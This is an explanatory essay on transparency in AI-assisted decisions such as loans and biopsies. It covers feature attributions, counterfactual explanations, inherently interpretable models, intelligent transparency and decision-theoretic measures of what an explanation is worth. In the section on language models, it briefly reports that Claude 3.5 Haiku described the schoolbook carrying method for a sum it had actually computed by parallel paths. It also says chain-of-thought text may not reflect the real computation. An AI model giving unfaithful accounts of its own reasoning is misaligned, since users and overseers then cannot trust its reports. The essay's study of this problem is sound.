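# The goals of transparency in AI-supported decisions: informed and unbiased choices, and whether understandable outputs suffice

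## What transparency is for when a person decides with AI advice

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means making information about an AI system and its outputs available to people. It can help engineers find faults and regulators check compliance, but much of the debate concerns cases where a system gives advice and a person makes the decision. For example, a bank's software scores a loan application and a loan officer approves or refuses it, or a program marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray and a doctor makes the diagnosis. A common argument for transparency in such cases is that it lets the person make an informed and unbiased decision. People who accept this argument still disagree about how much transparency it requires, particularly whether it is enough for the person to understand the system's outputs.

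### Who advises, who decides and who bears the result

In the judge-advisor framework, which was developed to study human advice, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies this framework to language models. AI systems now advise on some important decisions, and Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, lists job interviews, loans and parole. In medicine, this use of AI is limited but growing. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding US physicians used at least one AI application in their practice, mostly for paperwork and summaries, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

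The user is the person who makes the decision with the system's advice, such as a doctor or loan officer. The affected person is the person the decision is about, such as a patient or loan applicant. Sometimes one person is both, as when someone asks a chatbot about their own symptoms, but usually they are different people who need different information. For example, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that a picture of which inputs mattered most for a result can help the attending doctor without helping the patient understand the result.

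Users can err by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or by rejecting right advice (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines the terms this way and distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude and may not show up in what people do. Both errors can be frequent in the same group of people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials. They overrode wrong advice on only 9.7% and accepted it on about 15%. They therefore responded appropriately on roughly 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

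A user who accepts all of an AI's advice avoids underreliance but also accepts every mistake. Ideally, users would have discernment, the ability to accept correct advice more often than incorrect advice. Reliance is also hard to measure from the outside, because a loan officer who agrees with the software may have reached the same decision without it.

### Why the advice is hard to see through

People wrote the rules of older AI programs by hand. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. In machine learning, as Walmsley explains, people supply the data, and the computer derives rules from the patterns it finds, then adjusts them as more data comes in. Much of the appeal is that the rules follow patterns nobody had noticed, but for the same reason even the developers can soon lose track of how the system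 works.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an extreme case. Developers train them on huge collections of text, and the strategies a model learns in training are spread over the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes. Anthropic wrote of its own models in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us".

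*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy or a lack of technical training from the opacity that comes with machine learning itself. The remedy depends on the cause. If a supplier keeps its scoring formula secret, disclosure solves the problem, and if the loan officer cannot read code, a course or a colleague may solve it. These remedies do little for a formula with millions of interacting parts, which the officer would not understand even if the supplier disclosed it.

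Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the field has no agreed definitions, and uses "transparency" only for information about how people design, test and govern a system. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses the word for insight into the model's mechanism. The broad definition at the start of this section covers both. Interpretability is narrower, the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. An explanation is information that comes with an output and is meant to show why the system produced it. A system can have one of these without the others. A bank could publish the error rates of its scoring system, its training data and the name of the firm that built it, and so be fairly transparent about a system that hardly anyone can interpret. It could also attach an explanation to every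 score without making the system as a whole easier to understand.

### One loan application and several kinds of explanation

In a hypothetical case, a loan officer opens an application and sees a score of 41, where the bank requires 50. Below the score, the officer reads that the applicant's short credit history lowered it by 12 points and that 4,000 more in yearly income would lead to approval.

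The line about credit history is a feature-importance explanation, which researchers also call an attribution. A feature is any item of input, such as income or age. Methods of this kind put a number on the contribution of each feature to the prediction, in the definition of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). Many of them do so by addition:

score = starting value + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

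The starting value is often the average score for some group of applicants. One widely used method calculates the contribution of credit history by comparing the system's scores with and without that feature, for every combination of the other features, and taking a weighted average of the differences. In this file the result is −12. Because this figure is relative to the starting value, a different comparison group could produce a different number for the same applicant.

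The line about income is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also using a loan, which the bank refuses at an income of £30,000 and would have granted at £45,000. To produce such an explanation, software searches for a file that reaches the required score and differs as little as possible from the real one. Somebody has to decide what counts as a small difference, for example whether 4,000 in income is a smaller change than two more years of credit history. Several counterfactuals can therefore be true of one applicant, and some are useless, such as that a person ten years older would have got the loan. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help the affected person, who may want to understand a decision,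 contest it or do better next time. They argue that none of these purposes requires explaining the system's internal logic.

The line naming credit history and the line naming income are consistent, because the first divides up the score that the applicant received and the second describes one way to gain the missing nine points. Each explanation has a scope, the set of conclusions that it supports, and any other conclusion that a reader draws from it is an out-of-scope inference. For instance, the counterfactual does not rank income above the other features, but *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) warns that readers may take it that way.

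Both lines are local explanations, which concern a single output; a global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole system. Local explanations for images are often saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. If the bank's system also read scanned payslips, a saliency map might shade the line with the monthly wage. The officer would then know that this line had influenced the result, but not how the system had used it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates this problem with a photograph of a dog, for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

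Rudin would rather do without such additions and build inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. For the loan, this could be a short scorecard that assigns points for income and for each year of credit history, which the officer can add up by hand. A strict test, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes from earlier work, is whether a person can inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output for a given input. A simple model need not be less accurate. US courts use a commercial system called COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. According to Rudin, a model with three rules that consider only age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. That is one comparison on tabular data, and it is little evidence about models for images or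 text. Xuan and colleagues add that a lay reader may still not understand a transparent model.

The case for such models is that their explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe how the system reached its output. Other explanations can lack this property. Many explanations of opaque systems come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and good imitation does not guarantee faithfulness. Rudin again uses crime prediction as the example. Suppose that a system uses age and criminal history but not race. In the available data both features correlate with race, so an imitating model could predict the system's outputs fairly well from race alone. It would then produce the explanation that the system rated a man as high-risk because he is black, which would be false even though the predictions matched.

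Language models raise the same worry more persuasively because they can explain their answers in fluent prose. So-called reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The reasoning system's steps cover a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on the coffee bean, while a system without such steps answered "sugar cube". If the bank used a reasoning model, the officer might read a sensible paragraph about steady wages and a short credit history, but that paragraph may not describe the computation behind the 41. Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that fixes the last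 digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

### What "informed" and "unbiased" mean

These techniques are means to an end, which policy texts often describe in terms of choice. In *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) says it wants people to understand how systems operate so that consumers, for example, "can make more informed choices". *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) similarly describes ideal transparency as giving people the tools to decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions are trustworthy. The goal of informed and unbiased choice is easy to endorse, whether or not it can also justify a legal duty to make systems interpretable, but both "informed" and "unbiased" need some explanation.

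An informed decision rests on correct beliefs about what bears on it, including how far the AI's advice can be relied on. The loan officer should know what the score of 41 estimates, such as the chance of repayment, and how often such scores are wrong for applicants like this one. What the system leaves out can matter just as much. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many of them may not know this. A judge who believes that the score already reflects a brutal assault will give the assault too little weight, even if the score is clearly presented. Similarly, if a loan applicant has just signed a contract for a better job, the officer needs to know whether the system had that information before deciding whether to adjust for it.

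Whether a decision is informed depends on the beliefs behind it, not on how it turns out. A loan officer with accurate beliefs can approve a sound applicant who then falls ill and defaults, and an officer with mistaken beliefs can get lucky. A single default is therefore poor evidence that the officer was misinformed.

"Unbiased" is harder to define because it has two senses, which the debate does not always distinguish. In both, bias is systematic. It skews results in one direction, whereas random errors balance out on average, according to *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST.

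In the first sense, bias is cognitive bias, a systematic error in a person's judgement. Where AI gives advice, the obvious example is automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine because it is a machine. The opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is good. An officer who sees the 41 first and then reads the rest of the file looking for reasons to refuse is biased in this sense, even if the habit hurts applicants from every group equally.

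The second sense of bias is unfairness, an unjustified disparity between groups of people, which can arise even when the user makes no mistake. Walmsley recounts how Amazon trained a recruitment tool on years of past applications, most of them from men, and the tool learned to mark down CVs containing words that relate to women. Even a careful recruiter with no cognitive bias could have passed this unfairness on if they had no way to see the pattern.

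Mental shortcuts and disparities between groups can also reinforce each other. Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues* quotes an example from the NIST report in which authorities lack information about a person and use the person's neighbourhood to fill the gap. This shortcut disadvantages people because of where they live. An explanation might correct the shortcut, expose the disparity, or do neither, and evidence that it does one is not evidence that it does the other.

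### Is it enough that people understand the output?

Suppose the loan officer understands everything on the screen. The bank has then provided an understandable output, meaning one whose intended reader can grasp its stated content and any explanation that comes with it. There are four views on whether the bank has also provided for an informed and unbiased decision. On the simplest view it has, because a person who grasps the output can weigh it, and weighing it is that person's job. A second view judges transparency by the decisions it makes possible, so an explanation that everybody understands but that helps nobody decide better would count for little. On a third view, the officer needs a good reason to rely on the score, such as a tested record of accuracy or a justification for using it at all, more than any insight into how the system works. The fourth view is based on respect for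 the officer and the applicant as people who make up their own minds. The bank therefore owes them an honest account and must not use explanations to manipulate them.

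## The view that understandable output is enough

Suppose the loan officer receives a true account of why the applicant scored 41, in words the officer can follow. The weak claim is that the officer must be able to understand the output for it to inform the decision. The strong claim is that an honest and understandable output is also sufficient, because it gives the officer everything that an informed and unbiased decision requires. Someone who holds only the weak claim can still ask for error rates, training or proof that decisions improve, which the strong claim makes unnecessary. Several prominent advocates of understandable AI hold only the weak claim, but much of the case for the strong one comes from their arguments.

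### Nobody can use what they cannot understand

An explanation can be complete and still be impossible for its reader to follow. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) discusses a system that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density. In a hospital, its grades agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. The system is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings the computer adjusts during training. The grade for an image can be deduced from a list of every setting, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the system outputs the most probable grade. Since the 1940s many philosophers of science have held that to explain something is to deduce it from laws and facts, and by that standard the list explains the output. The list would still explain the output if the network were a thousand times larger, but no radiologist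 could follow it.

Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really about understanding. They argue that people need interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into a more understandable one. This can mean narrowing the question, from how the network grades all images to why it graded this one as dense. It can also mean replacing the network with a simpler model that gives similar outputs, or restating the same content in a more familiar form. In the loan file, the line that takes off 12 points for a short credit history is an interpretation of a calculation the officer never sees.

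Whether an interpretation succeeds depends on the reader, since an engineer may understand what a radiologist does not. The definition of transparency in *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (Schelenz, Segal and Gal, 2020) requires that the particular user can understand the information. NIST (2021) goes further and takes interpretation to mean relating an output to the system's purpose and to the user's own goals and values. By that standard, an officer who knows that the score is 41 but not what the bank uses it for has not interpreted it.

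This argument makes the weak claim hard to dispute, but it does not establish the strong one. Erasmus and colleagues do not say that radiologists make better diagnoses when they have a more understandable explanation, and they leave the question of what makes explanations understandable to other research.

They also describe a difficulty in making output both honest and understandable. A decision tree, which is a flow chart of simple questions, can imitate a neural network as closely as one likes, but for useful networks the tree tends to become very large, and cutting it down to a readable size makes it less accurate. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) makes the more general point that people struggle to interpret the most accurate explanations and often cannot use the easiest ones to predict what the system will do.

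### The decision belongs to the user

A bank has much more control over what appears on the officer's screen than over how the officer interprets it, and arguably it should not want more control over the interpretation. The officer may know things that the system does not, or may weigh a risk differently from the people who designed the screen. If the designers counted an explanation as good only when it led to the decision they had in mind, they would in effect be making the decision themselves, which would be paternalistic. On this argument, a designer who has provided honest and intelligible information has done their part, and the officer is responsible for the rest.

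Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) take a similar view in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They deny that interpretable models necessarily create trust, since people who can inspect a model may well come to distrust it. Such models "simply allow users to decide whether to trust them". Schelenz and colleagues likewise treat clear disclosure as an ethical responsibility of the designer. Outside AI, Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, advise scientists to inform people, not persuade them. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, describe an existing practice that this argument opposes, in which systems select or emphasise explanations to guide users towards the AI's preferred decision.

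A bad result does not show that the information was at fault, either. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) gives an example from traffic planning in which six cars can take either of two routes, and every journey takes 83 units of time. When the drivers learn of a link road between the routes, each picks the quickest way, the stretches they now share fill up, and every journey takes 92 units. Judged by journey times, the information about the link road was a failure, even though it was true and easy to understand and every driver used it sensibly.

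*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* sets out what the designer has to provide, namely information with three attributes:

- **User-appropriate** information is understandable to its recipient in content, style and level of detail.
- **User-centred** information gives insight into the behaviour that users observe in their own dealings with the system.
- **Honest** information is true, as comprehensive as necessary, and free of any intent to deceive.

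A leaflet on how the bank trained its scoring system could be clear and honest without being user-centred, because it would not help the officer with the file on the screen.

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* comes close to the view that understandable output is enough when it discusses counterfactual explanations. If such an explanation showed that a decision rested on a protected characteristic, the discrimination would be obvious, and if it pointed to poor credit history, the user could reasonably trust the decision. In these easy cases, the user only has to understand the explanation to judge the decision correctly. But if a system used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, its explanation could cite the address, and the user might see nothing wrong with it.

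Elsewhere the paper recommends more than understandable output. It warns that too much disclosure can overwhelm people, and that explanations that do not identify causes could persuade them to trust a system that does not deserve it. It also says lay users should learn how much trust such systems deserve, which would be unnecessary if honest, understandable output were enough.

The argument from paternalism also fails to show that understandable output is enough. It counts against designers who push users towards a particular decision, but a bank can check whether its officers hold true beliefs without caring which loans they approve. It could ask them how often a score of 41 is wrong. If most of them did not know, the bank would have failed to inform them, however clear the screen was, and telling them the error rate would not be paternalistic.

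### Explanations serve many purposes

A third argument is that understanding is useful for so many things that no single task can measure its worth. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) explain why in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Some systems, such as software that sorts letters by postal code, need no explanation, because mistakes matter little or because people have tested the system well enough to trust it. Explanations become necessary when nobody can state the goal completely. For example, engineers cannot list every situation in which a partly self-driving car might fail, and a bank cannot list every hidden factor that might make its scoring discriminatory. An explanation can make such omissions visible.

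This differs from ordinary uncertainty. A bank with data on only a few borrowers can calculate how far off its estimates are likely to be, but it cannot do the same for a kind of unfairness nobody has thought of. An explanation might therefore leave a loan officer's decisions unchanged for months, and then reveal that the system relies on something nobody had thought to forbid. In a short experiment that measured only the officer's accuracy, the explanation would appear worthless.

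Weller lists eight purposes of transparency. Developers want to find faults and improve the system. Users want to understand roughly what it does so they can predict its behaviour in new circumstances. Society needs to know the system's strengths and limits. Someone who faces a particular decision, such as a refusal of credit, may want to check or challenge it. After an accident, an expert may have to trace what happened and establish who is liable. Transparency also helps people monitor the system and test it for safety. The last two purposes, making users comfortable enough to keep using the system and leading them to do something such as buy a product, mainly serve the organisation that deploys it.

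These purposes call for different explanations. A developer who learns that an image classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background would expect it to fail on a husky in the snow. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know about that one decision and has no use for this kind of detail about the bank's system.

Weller considers the first six purposes broadly beneficial, but only if the explanations are faithful, meaning that they convey a true understanding without hiding important details. Weller regards how to define and test faithfulness in practice as an open problem. Weller also does not treat understanding as the goal in every case. If a self-driving car passes demanding safety tests and almost never has an accident, it may make sense to allow it on the road even though nobody fully understands it.

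Explanations serve many purposes, which is a good reason not to judge them by one measured task, but they can still be tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves regard experiments with real users on real tasks as strong evidence, and they suggest measuring whether an explanation helps people identify errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. An explanation that did none of these things for anyone would be hard to defend by listing purposes it might have served.

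### Rudin's case for models that explain themselves

Weller's condition is hard to meet when a separate method explains an opaque system. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the bank's system on 90% of applications, the officer gets a wrong explanation in one case out of ten, without knowing which. Inherently interpretable models avoid this problem because they don't require a second model to explain them.

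Such a model can be large and still have short explanations. Rudin describes a lending model made up of separate rules. One rule refuses a loan if the credit history is too short and includes at least one bad account. Another refuses it if there are at least four bad accounts. The model could contain hundreds of these rules, but any one is enough for a refusal, so a refused applicant needs to see only one that applied to get a short, faithful explanation.

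Besides the comparison with COMPAS, Rudin cites a 2018 competition as evidence that readable models can be accurate. The credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and explain it afterwards. Interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and one from Rudin's own group won a prize. Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this result: a limited set of data often allows many models that are about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This is a conjecture about how often such models exist, and Rudin admits that finding them can take a lot of computation and expert work.

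The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against models that imitate other models. A partial explanation can be true. For example, the bank can rerun its system with 4,000 more in income and confirm that the score reaches 50, although this leaves out nearly everything else about the system. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also defends approximate explanations in science, provided that researchers state their limits and test their reliability. Readable models have a problem too, because it is not settled what makes a model readable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls it an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable for a given person.

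Rudin's remedy makes explanations faithful, which is a large part of being honest in the strong claim's sense. But the remedy does not commit Rudin to the strong claim, and Rudin rejects that claim for counterfactual explanations. A bank might tell a refused applicant that a job paying $500 more per week would have secured the loan. This can be true and clear, but the applicant might have found it much easier to pay off some debt, and the bank does not know that. Rudin therefore doubts that such explanations suffice for high-stakes decisions.

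### What the strong claim predicts

The plausibility of the strong claim depends on what "honest" means. If it means only that every statement is true, an explanation can be honest without being informative. Weller recounts a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said they had to make copies, which was true of everyone in the queue. If "honest" instead means that the output includes everything the user needs for an informed decision, the strong claim is true by definition. A version between these two is worth testing, in which people receive and understand a faithful explanation of an ordinary kind, such as a list of contributions or a counterfactual.

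Experimenters also have to measure understanding separately from decision quality. Otherwise, a defender of this view could say that every officer who decides badly had not really understood. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest suitable tests, such as giving people an explanation and a new input and asking them to predict the system's output, or asking them what would have to change for the output to be different.

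If the strong claim is right, loan officers who pass such tests should draw few out-of-scope inferences, such as that income matters most. They should show more discernment and less automation bias than colleagues who see only the score. If a faithful explanation shows that the system marks down one group of applicants without good reason, they should notice. Once they understand the explanation, telling them the system's error rates or giving them practice with feedback should add little. If officers who demonstrably understand the explanation still accept wrong scores as readily as right ones, the strong claim is false, but the weak claim could still be true.

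## The view that transparency is measured by the decisions it makes possible

A bank can test an explanation by comparing the decisions of loan officers who see it with those of officers who do not. People who judge transparency by the decisions it makes possible care more about this comparison than about whether the officers can say what the explanation means. They value understanding because it usually helps people decide well. Their view grew out of a criticism of disclosure that had nothing to do with AI.

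### From disclosure to intelligent transparency

In lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill asked why people reported less trust in public institutions even as those institutions published more about themselves than ever. She argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that disclosure ends secrecy but not necessarily deception. Few readers can sort and check large numbers of documents. Openness may even make the documents less honest, because people who know that the public will read everything they write may become evasive, as when a head teacher writes a bland reference.

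O'Neill thinks that people need to trust those who deserve it and distrust the rest, so institutions should not simply aim for more trust. A later briefing, *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), mentions Bernie Madoff, who defrauded investors of billions of dollars over almost two decades. More trust would not have helped them. To decide whom to trust, people have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable. O'Neill uses "transparency" narrowly, for "putting content in the public domain", and objects that people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess the content, and need communication instead. The PHG Foundation (2023), a health policy think tank, similarly complains that transparency often turns into mass disclosure with no regard for the audience.

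By this standard, a bank that gives its loan officers a link to the supplier's 200-page technical report has communicated very little, even though it has disclosed a lot. O'Neill holds that informed consent requires people to receive information whose accuracy they can check for themselves. For a loan officer, this might mean being able to find out, while reviewing an application, how often a score of 41 has been wrong.

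The statistician David Spiegelhalter applied these ideas to algorithms. *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (Spiegelhalter, 2018) credits O'Neill with the requirements that information be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had published almost the same list for research data under the name "intelligent openness". *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a blog post on the Society's behalf, warns that large-scale disclosure usually fails these criteria and that preparing data properly costs 1 to 10% of research funding. *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (Spiegelhalter, 2020) changed the term to "intelligent transparency".

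Those who think understandable output is enough want information to be accessible and intelligible. Spiegelhalter also wants people to be able to use it and assess whether it is true.

Whether people can use information depends on what they are trying to do. Spiegelhalter describes how Addenbrooke's, a hospital in Cambridge, narrowly missed the top rating of three stars under a complicated official formula. Its chief executive blamed delayed discharges and cancelled operations. After a lot of manual work, Spiegelhalter found that the hospital would have got its third star if four more of its 417 junior doctors had complied with a rule on working hours. Compliance would then have been 94.7%, which the formula rounds up to 95%, and the extra point would have carried through several further steps. This finding is very useful to a manager who wants a third star, but of little use for improving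 patient care.

Spiegelhalter warns that explanations "may confuse or mislead" and wants researchers to evaluate them by their effects. He proposes a procedure similar to the one for new drugs. Researchers would test the algorithm on existing data, compare it with people in a laboratory, run controlled trials in the field and then monitor it in routine use. An explanation that volunteers find clear in the laboratory would still need field trials and monitoring.

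### Explanations as means to an end

Buchholz (2022) generalizes the idea in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Before choosing a technique, which Buchholz calls an instrument, designers should decide what they want to explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal). They should use an instrument if and only if it furthers the end these choices determine. In practice, they have to work backwards from the goal to the understanding it requires, then to an explanation that could produce that understanding.

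According to the loan file, 4,000 more in yearly income would lead to approval. Buchholz considers such counterfactual explanations suitable for an applicant who wants to identify and contest a bad decision. They are much less suitable for someone who wants to get the loan next year, because they describe the scoring system but not how the factors it scores are connected in the world. The applicant might change jobs to earn the extra 4,000 and then lose points for having a new employer.

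This also answers the argument from the many purposes of explanations, since each purpose has its own standard. Even the same person can need different explanations at different times. An applicant interested in machine learning may want to know both why the bank refused the loan and how the system works internally.

Langer and colleagues had proposed a related model in 2021, in which understanding is a step towards what a stakeholder wants. An explanation can therefore fail at more than one point. An applicant who wants to appeal may misread the explanation, or may understand it but find no grounds for an appeal in it.

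Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, objects that Buchholz mostly describes the proximate aim, explaining some aspect of a system to somebody. The ultimate aim varies with the context and may have nothing to do with explanation. Boge cites a conference at which speakers asked the audience to imagine that they needed cancer surgery. They could choose a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, or a robot, with a 2% risk, but nobody knew how the robot operated. All but one chose the human. Explaining the robot might persuade such patients to accept it, and the ultimate aim would be to save lives.

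But if lives saved were the only measure, a reassuring falsehood about the robot could do as well as the truth. Someone who wants informed decisions must also require the improvement to come from correct beliefs.

### The biopsy problem

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this view into something that researchers can calculate. In their main example, a doctor decides whether a patient should have a biopsy, an invasive procedure to test for a disease. The doctor has two possible actions, biopsy or no biopsy. There are two possible states of the world, ill or healthy, and the doctor does not know which is the true one. A utility function *u*(*a*, *s*) gives a score to each action *a* in each state *s*:

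- a biopsy on an ill patient scores 1;
- a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0;
- no biopsy scores ε, a fixed number between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient is ill.

Before deciding, the doctor receives signals: the features *X* (such as an X-ray), the AI's prediction *Ŷ* and the explanation *Z*. The calculation also requires the probability of each combination of signal and state, such as how often a certain kind of shadow occurs together with the disease.

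Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows all these probabilities and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Without any information about the individual patient, this reasoner can only choose the action that is best on average. The result is the baseline:

R_∅ = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

If the ideal reasoner sees the features of each patient, it can choose a different action for each. The average result is the benchmark:

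R_X = average over *x* of ( max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *X* = *x*] )

For example, suppose 30% of patients have the disease and forgoing a biopsy is worth 0.5. Ordering a biopsy for everyone would score 0.3 on average and ordering none would score 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5. Now suppose 30% of patients have a certain sign on their X-rays, and 80% of those patients are ill. In every hundred patients, 24 of the 30 who are ill then have the sign. The other six are among the 70 patients without it, whose risk is therefore below 9%. The ideal reasoner orders a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above 50%, which means for every patient with the sign and for nobody else.

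| Who gets a biopsy | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every marked patient | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Half of the marked patients | 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.5 | 0.545 |
| Everybody | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 | 0.3 |

The benchmark is 0.59, so perfect use of the X-rays is worth 0.09 more than the baseline.

Without an explanation, a doctor might overlook the sign and order no biopsies. If an explanation helps the doctor recognise the sign in half of the marked patients and order biopsies for them, the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.545, which is half of the possible gain. A different explanation might persuade the doctor to order a biopsy for everyone, which would lower the score by 0.2. That explanation could be true and easy to understand. For example, a saliency map highlights something on every X-ray, including those of healthy patients, and a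 doctor might take every highlight for a sign of disease.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

The ideal reasoner would have gained nothing from either explanation. Guo and colleagues prove this in general as their Proposition 1:

R_{X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z} = R_{X ∪ Ŷ}

Someone who makes perfect use of the features and the prediction does no better when also given an explanation. The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. If a person can produce one signal from another without knowing anything more about the true state, the original signal is at least as valuable for every decision. Software computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so anyone who has these can in principle compute the explanation too. Adding the explanation therefore cannot raise the best achievable score, and it cannot lower that score because an ideal reasoner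 could ignore the explanation, so the two scores must be equal.

By the same reasoning, the prediction is worthless to an ideal reasoner who sees everything that went into it. Proposition 1 therefore counts against explanations only as much as it counts against AI advice in general. The ideal reasoner already knows how every possible X-ray relates to the disease, and hospitals use such software because no doctor knows this.

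The proposition also assumes that the reader sees all the system's inputs. If the bank's scoring system uses account records that the loan officer cannot open, a line saying that two missed payments lowered the score gives the officer new information. Where the user does see all the inputs, an explanation can help only by making up for imperfect reasoning. Guo and colleagues consider several kinds of imperfect reasoner:

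- A misinformed doctor picks up only part of what the X-ray shows. An explanation can help if it is easier to learn how the explanation relates to the disease than to learn this for the X-ray itself.
- A misoptimising doctor has the right beliefs but does not reliably choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation may help this doctor judge whether the AI is right, and so when to follow it.
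- An uninformed reader knows nothing about how X-rays or predictions relate to the disease, and so has no basis for judging an explanation. It would have to state something directly informative, such as the probability that the AI is right.

Many patients who read their own results probably resemble the uninformed reader. For them, a faithful account of which features mattered may be useless, while a plain error rate could help.

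### Three ways to put a value on an explanation

Guo and colleagues define and compare three values. The theoretical value, R_X − R_∅, is the most anyone could gain from the features, which is 0.09 in the made-up example. It depends only on the decision problem, so it is the same for every explanation, and researchers can calculate it before they recruit participants. If it is tiny, they have little reason to expect any explanation to improve decisions.

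The human-complementary value accounts for what people can already do. Researchers record the decisions that people make without the explanation, *A^H*, and calculate the score an ideal reasoner could get from those decisions alone. They subtract this score from the benchmark to get R_X − R_{A^H}. If a doctor already sends half of the marked patients for a biopsy and nobody else, an ideal reasoner who copied those decisions would score 0.545, leaving a value of 0.045.

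This figure measures how much information people's decisions contain, not how good the decisions are. Suppose a doctor interprets the sign backwards and orders biopsies only for unmarked patients. The doctor scores 0.21, far below the baseline. An ideal reasoner who saw these decisions would reverse them and score 0.59. The human-complementary value is therefore zero, even though this doctor badly needs help.

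The behavioural value is how much showing people the explanation changes the quality of their decisions. Researchers estimate it in an experiment that assigns the explanation at random. It was +0.045 and −0.2 for the two explanations in the biopsy example. It can be larger than the theoretical value, as when an explanation corrects the confused doctor's mistake, which would give a gain of 0.38. Guo and colleagues take such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because just telling participants how common the disease is could have improved their decisions.

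Comparing the values can show where an explanation fails. Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on harmless ones, and asked a reader to work out which model had produced a text. The reader was a third language model, standing in for a person. The explanation described up to five patterns that were active inside the model that wrote the text. Three patterns contained nearly all the information that an ideal reasoner needed, but the reader's accuracy improved by only 0.02 with three patterns and by 0.04 with five, so it left most of the available information unused. People might have done better or worse. Guo and colleagues also reanalyse earlier experiments with human participants, and dispute Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's advice.

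### An estimate from hospital data

To apply the biopsy problem to real patients, Guo and colleagues used a large collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. The disease was a heart disorder, which they inferred from blood tests, and they set the value of no biopsy at 0.5 for demonstration. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Under this scoring, each biopsy of an ill patient adds 0.5 and each needless biopsy subtracts 0.5, so a gain of 0.12 is like finding 24 more ill patients in every hundred without any needless biopsies.

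They compared four types of explanation. Two showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, and two showed a similar X-ray for which the system had made the same prediction or the opposite one. The similar X-rays were more informative on their own, but all four contained much less information than the features. A doctor would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray.

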